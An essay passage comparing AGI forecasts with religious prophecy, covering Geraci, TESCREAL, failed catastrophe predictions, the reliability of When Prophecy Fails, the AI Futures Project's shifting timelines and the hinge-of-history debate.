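Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies, developed the best-known version of the comparison. His *Apocalyptic AI* (2008) identifies three main elements in early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought: believers feel alienated in this world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to live there in purified bodies. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), he draws these ideas from Revelation, Paul's letters and three ancient Jewish texts, 1 Enoch, 2 Baruch and 4 Ezra. He also finds them in four popular science books, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and two by Kurzweil.

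| | Ancient apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong with the world | Evil makes good people suffer | Bodies make people learn slowly, forget quickly and die |
| What will put it right | God, soon and according to plan | Technological evolution, soon and inevitably |
| The new world | A kingdom free of evil | Cyberspace, and in the end a universe that thinks |
| The new bodies | Glorified and angelic | Machines that run copies of human minds |
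| The dead | God resurrects them | Computers simulate them so well that the copies count as the originals |

The resemblance extends to the order of events. In Revelation, Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years before the Earth is destroyed and a New Jerusalem replaces it. In *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, Geraci and Robinson (2019) see the influence of this sequence in the belief that technology will create a paradise on Earth before machines replace biological life.

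Geraci argues that Jewish and Christian ideas caused these beliefs about AI, and supports this by comparing the West with Japan. Shinto, a traditional Japanese religion, finds sacred power in natural and manufactured objects. Shinto priests often performed rituals for the first industrial robots in Japanese factories. Japanese writers on robotics tend to welcome robots into everyday life, while Moravec and Kurzweil hope that people will leave their bodies and join the machines.

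The contrast is good evidence that religion affects what people want from machines, but weaker evidence that it caused the belief in mind uploading, since people who have never heard of Revelation also want to avoid aging and death. Geraci thinks the predictions matter "whether or not they are plausible", because they influence public debate and funding, and judging them isn't his main aim.

Most of the table has no counterpart in recent forecasts of AGI. The definitions of HLMI and the superhuman AI researcher don't include uploaded minds or the resurrection of the dead, and a researcher who answers "2047" in a survey may expect neither. *AI 2027* fits the pattern more closely. As Lindsay points out, one of its two endings is "unimaginably amazing in almost every way", and in the other AI wipes out almost everyone.

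### Looking for prophets and prayers

In *Prophetic memory*, Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh (2026) argue that public figures who talk about AI use the habits of biblical prophets without meaning to. Their "AI prophets" include Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Geoffrey Hinton and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. They compare Harari's warning that AI could turn the universe into "a realm of utter darkness" with Jeremiah's vision of heavens that "had no light".

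Some of their other examples are less convincing. They treat Altman's phrase "we'll see in the coming years" as prophetic, admitting that it may sound commonplace but arguing that what matters is who says it. They treat Harari's denial that he is a prophet as another echo of the Bible, because the prophet Amos denied it too. If claiming to be a prophet and denying it both count, anyone famous who talks about the future of AI would seem to qualify. They also searched for articles that combined AI with words such as "apocalypse", so their examples can't show how common this language is.

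Lagerkvist and colleagues quote a forecast from Altman that we can now check. In September 2022 he said that people were wrong to think language models would never add to human scientific knowledge. Four years later, OpenAI published the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that its AI had found. Lagerkvist and colleagues note that one biblical test of a false prophet was whether the predictions failed, and this prediction came true.

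Ordinary users also talk about AI in religious terms. For *Prompts and Prayers* (2026), Cheres, Groza and colleagues collected 2,051 posts and comments from six Reddit forums, including ones about futurism, philosophy and Christianity. They used a language model to extract religious or spiritual claims and group them into themes. Some users hoped that AI would let them live forever, some consulted ChatGPT like an oracle, and some Christians feared that AI would help to produce the Antichrist. The researchers call this outlook "GPTheology".

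The researchers believe the religious framing came from the users themselves, but they found the texts by searching for phrases such as "AI god", "worship AI" and "pray to AI". A search like that will find religious language however rare it is. Some of the users were also joking, including one who was polite to chatbots so that "when the AI revolution comes, it will spare me".

The anthropologist Beth Singler studied two communities more closely. According to Geraci and Robinson, she argues that anxiety underlies both the hope and the fear in apocalyptic visions of AI. Her hopeful example was a British university conference of transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits. One speaker told the audience, mostly students, that they should work urgently to end all suffering. When Singler suggested that their search for an ultimate moral truth sounded religious, they strongly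 denied it.

Her example of fear came from the online forum LessWrong. In 2010 a user called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence might punish anyone who knew it was possible but didn't help create it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, banned the topic and said the post had psychologically harmed some readers. Some members noticed how much the idea resembled the threat of hell. The episode shows that a mostly atheist community can reinvent a religious fear, but Roko's argument doesn't depend on AGI being close.

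### Key figures in history

Melton (1985), in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, writes that members of millennial religious groups feel in touch with "cosmic history", believe they are "key individuals in the flow of human history", and expect history to end soon, or at least to take a decisive turn. This is close to what we have called a privileged witness.

Some leading figures in AI describe their own position in similar terms. Altman told an interviewer that "you and I are living through this once-in-human-history transition", after which humans will no longer be the smartest things on the planet. Hinton said, "We're trying to wake people up." The physicist Max Tegmark told Fauria that the heads of the four big American AI companies were like prophets with four versions of the same gospel. He said each of them claims that AI is so dangerous "that I have to do it and nobody else".

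Believing in one's own historical importance is normally a warning sign, because very few people are that important. But if AGI arrives in the next few years, the people who run the leading AI companies will have been major historical figures, so their self-image follows from their forecast. Anyone who calls that self-image grandiose is already assuming that the forecast is wrong, and so can't use the grandiosity as evidence against it.

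Melton's description fits other forecasters less well. Members of the groups he describes expect some higher force to rescue them as a faithful remnant. Yudkowsky expects that if anyone builds superhuman AI under current conditions, it will kill "literally everyone on Earth". Superforecasters and the thousands of researchers who answer surveys usually claim no special role for themselves.

### Seven movements or one religion?

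According to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*, the philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru introduced the acronym TESCREAL in 2023 for seven overlapping movements that they think are driving the race to build AGI.

| Movement | Main idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Use technology to overcome the limits of body, mind and lifespan |
| Extropianism | A 1990s community that discussed AI, mind uploading and settling other planets |
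| Singularitarianism | The singularity would be good, and people should help to bring it about |
| Cosmism | Humans will merge with technology and fulfil most of the promises of religion |
| Rationalism | Learn to reason better, especially about big questions |
| Effective altruism | Apply similar reasoning to ethics and charity |
| Longtermism | Treat improving the far future as a moral priority |

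In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, Gebru and Torres trace AGI's rise as a dominant goal in AI largely to the eugenics movement. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a eugenicist. Torres calls the whole bundle of ideologies a "secular religion" because it promises immortality and a paradise without suffering. Torres is speaking partly from experience, having left evangelical Christianity for transhumanism and said that it filled "a religion-shaped hole".

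The movements have links to AI companies. Altman has said that Yudkowsky got many people interested in AGI and was "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. Many of Anthropic's founders had ties to effective altruism, as did some of its early backers.

The philosopher Seth Lazar objects that the label is "highly polemical" and ignores other strands in the history of AI. The rationalist writer Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, concedes that it helps outsiders notice assumptions that many people in Silicon Valley share, but points out that people who share assumptions can still hold different beliefs. Brennan compares these people to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and free speech. Yudkowsky, for example, wants to stop AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying it will cause deaths.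 An effective altruist may worry about AI without supporting mind uploading.

Torres replies that doomers and accelerationists belong to one ideological family and want the same future, but disagree about how to reach it. Globaia, which has published a simplified guide to the bundle, adds that Gebru and Torres's claim is about the ideologies behind the race to build AGI, and that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to those ideologies.

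Even if Gebru and Torres are right about why people want to build AGI, it is still unclear when AGI will arrive. A quasi-religious desire for AGI could make people expect it too soon, but it could also attract effort and money that speed up its development.

### A century of catastrophes that didn't happen

A secular version of the argument compares fear of AI with earlier predictions of catastrophe. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, an April 2026 essay by Ben Landau-Taylor, argues that people in the West have expected technology to destroy civilisation ever since the First World War. In each case, he says, intellectuals describe something that would be catastrophic if taken to an extreme. Some then vividly describe how it could happen within a decade or two, and activists and journalists drop the caveats. After twenty or thirty years without a catastrophe, most people lose interest.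 Landau-Taylor thinks people who fear AI are making the same unjustified leap from "possible" to "soon".

His examples failed for different reasons, and they don't all count equally against the people who gave the warnings.

| Prediction | What happened | How much it counts against the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Air raids will wipe out European civilisation | The raids came, but civilisation survived | A lot, because the danger arrived and was smaller than feared |
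| Overpopulation will cause mass starvation and collapse in the 1970s | Food became more abundant | A lot |
| Pollution will make the world uninhabitable | Most wealthy countries required industry to clean up | Less, because people acted |
| Nuclear war will block out the sun and cause global famine | There was no nuclear war | Little, though later studies of smoke have weakened the theory |

Palladium credits industry with solving the pollution problem, but also notes that governments made companies install the equipment. Manufacturers also replaced the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer. A warning that leads people to remove a danger ends up on the list of failed prophecies, just as a baseless warning does. Biblical prophets faced the same difficulty. Lagerkvist and colleagues explain that the prophets warned of disasters partly because people still had a chance to avert them.

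The record also has a selection effect, because only survivors can look back on it. If technology had given humanity a 10 percent chance of extinction every decade, the chance of surviving a century would have been 35 percent, compared with 90 percent if the risk had been 1 percent a decade. Survival would normally be evidence for the lower risk, by 2.6 to one. But nobody could have observed the other outcome, so some people argue that survival is evidence for neither. Others reply that a prisoner who survives a firing squad can still suspect that the soldiers meant to miss, even though he couldn't have observed his own death. The problem is smaller for most of Landau-Taylor's cases, because famine or the collapse of industry would have left many survivors to record it.

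A bigger limitation is that the record Landau-Taylor cites is of predicted catastrophes, not of predicted dates for new technologies. People in the 1930s who expected far more destructive weapons were right, and the atomic bomb came within fifteen years, but they were wrong that the next war would end civilisation. Someone could accept Landau-Taylor's whole argument, conclude that AGI probably won't destroy humanity, and still expect it to arrive in 2028. The record of past AGI forecasts is a better comparison for judging timelines, and it is also poor.

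### When a belief's origin counts against it

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of treating a belief as false because of where it came from. A chemist who gets an idea from a dream may still be right, and other chemists can test the idea.

*The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) is a clear example of the fallacy. It sets out a six-stage pattern for stories about the end of the world: a corrupt present, a prophecy, a time of suffering, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue, and utopia. Warnings about AI fit this pattern, and Thelot concludes that they matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties". But Thelot also illustrates the pattern with an asteroid that scientists divert at the last second. If astronomers found a real asteroid on course for Earth, their warning would fit most of the pattern too, and governments would be foolish to ignore it.

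A belief's origin does matter when other people rely on the believer's word. Suppose a reader gives AGI by 2030 a 20 percent chance and then hears that an expert expects it. If the expert would be twice as likely to say so when it was true as when it was false, the reader should go up to 33 percent. But if the reader then learns that the expert longs for immortality and would have predicted AGI by 2030 whatever the evidence, the prediction is not evidence either way. The reader should go back to 20 percent, but no lower.

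The comparison to religion can cast much more doubt on forecasts based on authority or intuition than on forecasts based on a measured trend, because readers can check the trend without trusting the forecaster.

In *Engineering Prophecies*, an essay from about 2018, Geraci uses the parallels with apocalyptic religion to cast doubt on the predictions, pointing out that no apocalyptic vision has ever come true. This is an argument from a base rate, not simply the genetic fallacy, but it depends on which group AGI belongs to. The base rate is zero for visions of the end of the world, but much higher for technologies that many well-funded companies are trying to build. Geraci grants that technical progress is "quantifiable", which makes it more promising evidence than a vision. He also wrote that the future Moravec predicted looked hardly closer than it had in the 1980s, which still seems right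 about uploading minds but not about machine intelligence.

Lindsay also compares talk of AGI to prophecy, and puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at about zero. His separate reason for this estimate is that computers don't "give a damn" and so can't make the commitments that human judgement requires. Unlike the comparison to prophecy, this argument is about machines, but it doesn't seem to justify near-certainty, because AI has already done original mathematics without caring about the result.

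### How a forecast differs from a prophecy

Many AGI forecasters explicitly allow for being wrong. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, for instance, estimated the probability that AGI would not arrive this century. A forecast can be scored if it attaches a probability to a date and a defined milestone. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has published a Doomsday Clock since 1947, and it first cited AI in 2024, but nobody can score "seven minutes to midnight" because it doesn't give the probability of a defined event by a given date.

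Forecasters also revise their dates. Kokotajlo has twice changed his forecast well before the date he had predicted, whereas religious groups often revise theirs only after the date has passed without the predicted event.

The most important difference is that outsiders can check much of the evidence about AI. The Panacea Society, a religious group founded in the English town of Bedford in 1919, believed that a sealed box of prophecies contained the secret of eternal peace. According to Geraci and Robinson, its members campaigned for bishops to come and open the box, but nobody ever opened it. By contrast, a sceptic can give an AI model a programming task and see whether it succeeds, or use a computer to check a proof. People can still disagree about what the results imply for AGI, and a forecaster who badly wants AGI may read too much into them.

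These differences distinguish claims better than they distinguish people. Palladium reports that Yudkowsky makes a point of not giving dates, but in 2024 he told a journalist that humanity's remaining time looked "more like five years than 50". Judges can test Kurzweil's 2029 forecast about the Turing test, but it is hard to imagine what measurement could disprove his claim to Fauria that by 2045 "we'll be a million times more powerful".

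## What do people do when a predicted date passes?

The best-known answer is that they become more convinced. It comes from *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They studied a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages. Martin predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. Much of the book's account appears to be false, which is a reason not to apply its answer to people who still expect AGI soon after earlier dates have failed.

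### The flood that didn't come

According to the book, Martin's group made little effort to recruit before the date and turned most reporters away. When no saucer came, Martin wrote down a new message saying that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Members then contacted the newspapers themselves. Festinger explained this with cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with the facts. Someone who has given up a great deal for a prophecy finds it painful to admit a mistake. Recruiting others eases the discomfort, because a belief seems more likely to be true when more people share it.

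*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) compares the book with Festinger's newly unsealed papers and with UFO magazines of the time. The group had been recruiting for months. Its members planned a book, sent announcements to editors and lectured visitors, and the researchers' own notes from before the flood date describe "a vigorous attempt to sell those kids" on the prophecy. *When Prophecy Fails* also treats similar events differently. In early December, Martin spent over an hour explaining her beliefs to a man who had come to sell her cemetery plots, and the book places this in a period of little recruiting. On 18 December she spent an hour and a half explaining them to an Air Force sergeant, and the book counts this as energetic recruiting.

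The researchers also influenced the group they were studying. Members called Riecken "Brother Henry" and thought he had a special spiritual role, a belief he encouraged. On the night of the failure, he mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out. He told the doctor Charles Laughead, one of her chief followers, that he was losing faith, and Laughead replied with a passionate speech about refusing to doubt. Martin wrote the message that rescued the prophecy only after Riecken went back inside and announced that his doubts were gone. Another observer faked messages from extraterrestrials. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* notes that the researchers and their paid observers made up a third of the group.

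Kelly's evidence about recruiting is strong, but the evidence that Martin recanted is weaker. In 1955 she told a UFO magazine that she "really didn't expect to be picked up physically", and Laughead suggested to the same magazine that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted". They sound more like they were reinterpreting the prophecy than admitting it was wrong. Kelly found no record of Laughead or his wife formally recanting. The group dissolved, but Martin had left the area under threat of being committed to a mental hospital, so its members may have scattered for reasons other than loss of faith.

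The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that Kelly focused too narrowly on recruiting, since Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFO beliefs after the prophecy failed. *Prophecy and Dissonance* (2009) had already objected that scholars were reducing Festinger's theory to whether believers recruit. Kelly replies that the followers believed in UFOs before they met Martin, so only continued belief in her prophecy would support *When Prophecy Fails*. In a LessWrong discussion, *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, one reader joked that if Kelly is right, Festinger's own prediction failed and he responded by promoting it vigorously. The theory of cognitive dissonance could still be right even if its most famous example is not.

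### Do groups survive a failed prophecy?

Later researchers mostly failed to find the increase in recruiting. In 1962, Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden published a study of a Pentecostal group that expected a nuclear war. About 135 people entered shelters on 4 July and stayed underground for 42 days. According to Melton, their leader asked them afterwards, "Did you have victory?", and they answered, "Yes, praise the Lord!" They reread the prophecies and decided that none had predicted an imminent attack. The group made no greater effort to convert anyone, although reporters were watching.

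Kelly describes three other studies. Robert Balch and colleagues found that a Baha'i group became smaller, less convinced and less enthusiastic after its predicted apocalypse didn't happen. Joseph Zygmunt found that the Jehovah's Witnesses, who have predicted the end several times, recruited less after a prediction failed, and Richard Singelenberg found the same among Dutch Witnesses after a prophecy about 1975 failed. The Jehovah's Witnesses still exist, so a failed prediction can hurt a movement's recruiting without ending it.

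Melton argued in 1985 that scholars should discard the claim about recruiting, but he believed that groups usually survive a failed prediction because it is only one part of a larger set of beliefs and friendships. Lorne Dawson reached a similar conclusion about survival in a 1999 review. Kelly (2025), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, argues that survivorship bias misled them both, since groups that lasted are easier to find than groups that disappeared.

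The bias can be large. Suppose 100 groups make failed predictions and 20 survive. If historians find 18 of the 20 survivors but 8 of the 80 groups that collapsed, their records will contain 26 groups, 69 percent of which survived.

Kelly also found mistakes in the reviews. Of five groups that Melton cited as survivors, two had broken up immediately, one had lost many members, and the fate of another could not be verified. Dawson counted a Canadian group as a survivor although it was defunct according to his own source. Kelly found that even in the cases scholars recorded, the most common outcome was that the group ended.

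Groups did better when they based their prophecy on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, than when it came from one person's revelations. Believers can decide that someone misread the Bible and still trust the Bible, but a failed revelation discredits the only person who could receive one. Expectations of AGI are more like the Bible-based prophecies because they rest on published measurements and visible products, so we should expect them to outlive any one forecaster's mistake.

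It is also more reasonable to keep expecting AGI after a predicted date than it was to keep expecting Martin's flood. Her prediction was proved false when 21 December passed without one. If a forecaster gives AGI a 10 percent chance of arriving in a particular year and it doesn't, that is only weak evidence against the forecast, and AGI may still arrive the next year.

### Five ways to respond

When a predicted date looks wrong, the forecaster can admit the error, move the date, redefine the milestone, claim partial success, or stop talking about it. Religious history has an example of each response.

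| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Admit the error | William Miller, who expected Christ's return in 1843 and then in 1844, wrote, "I confess my error" |
| Move the date | Some of his followers chose 1854 |
| Redefine the event | Others decided that on the predicted day Christ had entered a sanctuary in heaven, where nobody could see him |
| Claim partial success | The Pentecostals in the shelters concluded that God had used them to warn the world |
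| Fall silent | Martin's later teachings fill 24 books, none of which describes or defends the flood prophecy |

AI forecasters have done most of these things too, though usually before the date arrived.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave one of the clearest admissions of error, in his case of having been too cautious. In 2021 his median for AGI was about 2060, partly because he assumed, perhaps fairly, that people interested in AI were biased towards early dates, or were in the field because they already believed in them. In July 2022, when results came in for two of the tests he had forecast, he wrote that he and other forecasters had "badly underestimated progress". He moved his median to about 2050, and by mid-2024 it was 2035, according to the AI Futures Project.

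The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive by 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The change may be smaller than it looks, because the 2010 date was for supercomputers and he had given 2030 for personal computers. Like I. J. Good in 1970, Moravec changed his date years before the old one arrived.

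Shane Legg may have redefined his milestone when he attached his old date of 2028 to "minimal AGI", but his earlier wording is too vague for us to be sure. The AI Futures Project openly changed what its forecasts assume in August 2026, when Lifland and colleagues announced that they would now assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. They admitted that they had been unclear about this, and that some of them had already been assuming it while their published materials implied the opposite.

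This condition gives Lifland and colleagues a ready excuse if their dates fail. Zygmunt found that some religious groups blamed a failed date on a force that had interfered with the timetable, and forecasters could blame a government slowdown of AI in the same way. But Lifland and colleagues named the excuse in advance, and a slowdown would be a public event that other people could check.

In 1998, Herbert Simon called his 1957 predictions "highly successful", although a computer had become chess champion thirty years later than he had predicted. The AI Futures Project was more modest in August, when Lifland and colleagues judged that the world was moving at 70 to 90 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*. They called the scenario's account of mid-2026 "more of a miss", since China had apparently not merged its AI projects into one national effort.

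Some of their choices in that review favored them. Their largest error was in predicting how much the public would worry about AI, and they wondered whether they should have used a different survey question. They may be right, but people rarely question a measure that supports their views. They also removed some older predictions from the average, including those for mid-2025 test scores. AI had fallen well short of one of those predictions, so removing them may have improved the grade.

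Silence is the hardest response to document, and there is no clear case of it among prominent AI forecasters. Someone who stops mentioning a forecast may be embarrassed or may have moved on to other work. We can study only the reactions of forecasters who kept writing, which creates a survivorship bias. The AI Futures Project is therefore a useful case to follow, but probably not a typical one.

### How the AI Futures Project changed its dates

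The group was unsure of its date from the beginning. The scenario's launch post, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Over the next 16 months, Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo moved their median forecasts later, then earlier. In the table, "Automated Coder" means AI that could replace a company's whole programming staff.

| Time of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
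|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo first delayed their dates for different reasons. Lifland moved his in July 2025 because the group had corrected its computer model and because of evidence that AI assistance could slow programmers down. Kokotajlo gave his new date in August after a conversation with another forecaster, Ryan Greenblatt, whose reasoning he largely accepted. By November he wrote that progress seemed "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario".

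In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a new model that predicted later dates, mostly because of faults in the old model. Newspapers reported that a leading expert had delayed his prediction, which made it sound as if AI had disappointed him. With Lifland's estimates, the old model had predicted a "superhuman coder", a somewhat harder milestone than the Automated Coder, in January 2027. The new one predicted it in December 2031. The group broke down the five-year difference as follows.

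| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| A smaller speed-up from AI before it can automate all coding | About 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | About 1 year |
| Including the computing power that experiments need | About 1 year |
| New estimates for other inputs, mostly about time horizons | About 1 year |

Only 0.6 years of the delay came from time horizons growing more slowly than the old model had predicted. The largest share came partly from a bug and partly from an assumption the group hadn't realised it was making, that software improvements would not become harder to find.

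This should reduce our trust in the group's models more than slow progress would have, because slow progress is partly bad luck. But Lifland had expected his model to contain mistakes he hadn't found, so in April 2025 his own median for the superhuman coder was 2030, later than the model's.

Kokotajlo also said he would move his dates earlier if test results kept improving at the current pace or if AI companies' revenue grew fourfold or more in 2026, and later if revenue only doubled. He thought improvement in the test results would more likely than not slow within a year or two.

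The slowdown had not come by April 2026. Kokotajlo and colleagues had assumed that time horizons doubled every 5.5 months, but after new measurements Kokotajlo revised his estimate to 4 months and Lifland revised his to 4.5. Both moved their dates earlier by well over a year, and the medians for AGI also moved earlier, by about a year and a half.

One of Kokotajlo's reasons was more subjective than the others. He had thought that AI would need an 80 percent time horizon of three years to replace a company's programmers, but he lowered this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Reaching one year instead of three takes about 1.6 fewer doublings. At four months per doubling, that brings the date forward by roughly six months, so his impression of one model may account for a substantial part of the change in his forecast.

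In August, Lifland and colleagues added two methods that don't depend on time horizons. One extends the trend in AI companies' revenue. The other starts from how much AI speeds up programmers and assumes that the extra speed doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers were working at twice their normal speed, that the extra speed doubled every 5 months, and that replacing them would require a 20-fold speed-up. On these estimates, the extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

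The date depends heavily on the first of these estimates. METR had measured a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, though it thought those figures were too low. Anthropic's employees estimated a speed-up of 4 times. The date becomes May 2029 with a speed-up of 1.2 and September 2027 with a speed-up of 4.

When Kokotajlo put his estimates into the group's full model, he was struck that all three methods gave similar dates. The agreement made him slightly more confident, and he also moved his date a month earlier because *AI 2027* was still roughly on track. But the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, knowing what they had previously forecast. Lifland and colleagues admit that they may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm" their existing views, and Lifland looked at the results of a simple version of the speed-up method before choosing his inputs. The group published its forecast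 of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 on 10 November 2026, three months after this update.

### Telling an honest revision from an evasion

Honest revisions and evasions can look the same from outside, since both leave the forecaster with a new date. A revision is more likely to be honest if the forecaster fixed the milestone in advance, sometimes moves the date earlier and sometimes later, and gives a reason for the change that other people can examine.

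Predicted dates can be compared when the milestone stays the same. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the superhuman coder with the easier Automated Coder, which could have hidden part of the delay, but it also published the new model's date for the old milestone, so readers could see the full five-year delay. Its change of conditions in August makes comparison harder, because nobody can tell how much earlier the previous forecasts would have been under the new assumption.

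Moving a predicted date both earlier and later is good evidence against the simplest kind of evasion, in which AGI is always a few years away. Kokotajlo and colleagues subtitled their April update "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" A forecaster who only moves the date later isn't necessarily evasive, but if the date slips by a full year every year, that needs an explanation.

Someone who merely follows their colleagues' mood will also move their predicted date in both directions. The podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes a widespread swing in 2025 towards later dates, followed by a swing back. By the time its host, Rob Wiblin, published a video explaining why experts' dates had moved later, the mood was already changing again. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop", and two months later he called them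 "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession". The agents had improved, but probably by less than the change in his descriptions suggests.

The reason a forecaster gives for changing a date is therefore the most useful check, especially if the forecaster named it beforehand. Kokotajlo wrote in December that continued fast progress on tests would move his dates earlier, and in April it did, so this reason is hard to explain as an excuse he invented afterwards. He also gave a softer reason, that one model was impressive, which he had not named in December.

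Kokotajlo had some private information that pointed towards earlier dates, and he wrote in the same December post that he expected his next update to go that way. If he expected his probabilities for earlier dates to rise on average, he made a small mistake by not raising them already. But he may only have meant that a small move earlier was likely and a large move later was possible, which would be consistent with his forecast at the time.

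A forecaster can pass all these checks and still be wrong. Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder about two years earlier between January and August 2026, so a reader in August had little reason to expect it to stay there. The published ranges are a better guide than the medians. Writing with colleagues, Lifland gave the Automated Coder an 80 percent chance of arriving between June 2027 and October 2070, a range that includes every median he had given since 2021, even those for AGI.

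## How likely is it in advance that we live at a decisive moment?

Some critics doubt forecasts of imminent AGI before they look at any evidence about AI. Human history is so long, they argue, that it would be a great coincidence if its most important event fell within our lifetimes. In *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, the essayist Freddie deBoer supposes that humanity will last 300,000 years in total. A 100-year life covers 0.033 percent of that (he mistakenly writes .33), which he considers a poor chance of overlapping with the most important period. He aims the argument at Sam Altman, Ray Kurzweil, Eliezer Yudkowsky and many others.

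Scott Alexander, in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, replies that the answer depends on what we count. Asteroids strike whatever people do, so we should count years, which gives a 0.03 percent chance that the biggest strike in human history falls within a given lifetime. For the greatest playwright we should count people, and about 7 percent of everyone who has ever lived is alive now. For an invention we should count technological progress, and Alexander estimates that about 15 percent of all progress so far has happened since deBoer was born. He counts two past revolutions, the agricultural and the industrial, so he doubles the figure to get a 30 percent chance of another change as large in a lifetime.

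Alexander later co-wrote *AI 2027* and is hardly neutral. His figure is one lifetime's share of past progress, so it is much too high if most progress is still to come. Even 30 percent over forty years is only 8 or 9 percent a decade. But deBoer's figure is clearly wrong for AGI, because it implies that a century in the Stone Age was as likely to produce AGI as this one.

### The hinge of history

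The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that "we live during the hinge of history". *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2020) describes two views that could support this claim. The first is that humanity can now destroy itself but will be safer in a few centuries, once it has grown wiser or spread to other planets. The second is that someone will soon invent a technology, most likely superhuman AI, that lets whoever controls it impose their values on the future forever.

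MacAskill thinks Parfit's claim is probably false. He measures influence by how much good a person could expect to do by spending a given amount of money or time directly, rather than investing it for later. He tests the hypothesis that humanity's total population, past and future, will be astronomically large and that we are among its most influential members.

His prior, or probability before any specific evidence, comes from the self-sampling assumption, which is that each of us should reason as if we were a random person from everyone who will ever live. A random Scot has a 100 in 5.4 million chance of being among the 100 funniest people in Scotland. Similarly, if humanity settles 0.1 percent of the stars in our galaxy, a trillion trillion people may be still to come, and a random person's chance of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion, about as likely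 as being dealt three royal flushes in a row. If only a hundred trillion people are to come, the chance is one in 100 million.

Evidence can overcome a tiny prior. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is astronomically unlikely, yet we believe it when we see it. But if the cards come out in perfect order, we suspect that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill finds the claim that we live at the hinge of history "fishy" in the same way, because faulty reasoning could easily lead people to believe it. He quotes Li Si, who urged the ruler of Qin more than 2,200 years ago to unify China because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

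Overcoming such a prior would take extraordinarily strong evidence. Statisticians measure the strength of evidence with a Bayes factor, or likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. A clinical trial that just reaches the usual standard of significance has a ratio of about 3, and statisticians conventionally call a ratio of 100 "decisive". Raising a probability from one in 100 million to one in ten takes a ratio of about 10 million. MacAskill doubts that informal arguments about future technology could come close to that.

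He also argues that if knowledge keeps growing, people in later centuries will be better placed than we are to do good. An educated European in 1600 believed in werewolves and thought slavery was natural, and would have done more good by leaving money to us than by spending it.

### Does the argument assume that we survive?

In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Andreas Mogensen (2022) replies that MacAskill addresses a different claim from Parfit's. Parfit thought this period was decisive largely because humanity might not survive it, while MacAskill's hypothesis assumes that humanity survives and fills the galaxy.

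Without that assumption, the prior is much higher. Let *N* be the number of present and future people, in millions. If we knew *N*, the chance of being among the million most influential would be 1/*N*. Since we don't, we have to average 1/*N* over the possible values of *N*. Dividing 1 by the average *N* would give far too small an answer, because a few enormous futures make that average huge. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last. That possibility alone contributes 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about one in 77,000, which is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's lowest figure.

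One in 77,000 is still small, and raising it to one in ten would take a likelihood ratio of about 8,600. But the example also shows that ranking individuals is a strange way to test whether a time is decisive. If the present generation were the last, everyone alive would have lived at the decisive moment, yet only one person in 7,700 would be among the top million. Claims about AGI are usually about a generation, so the prior for one person's rank is too low to use for them.

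Mogensen also uses MacAskill's method to criticize the argument from the trend, which implies that we are more influential than any earlier generation. That would be unlikely for a person chosen at random. He finds the line between spending and investing unclear, too, because MacAskill treats recruiting more altruists as investment but seems to treat changing a society's values through religion as spending.

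A random-person prior also ignores what we know about how early we live. Roughly 100 billion people have lived so far, so if a trillion trillion are yet to live, we are among the first ten-trillionth of all people. We would be that early whether or not our time is decisive, so the useful question is how often people near the start of a long history make its most important choices. MacAskill agrees that living on one planet, in a civilisation that is still small, should raise our estimate a lot, but he thinks this is evidence about the next few thousand years, not our lifetimes in particular.

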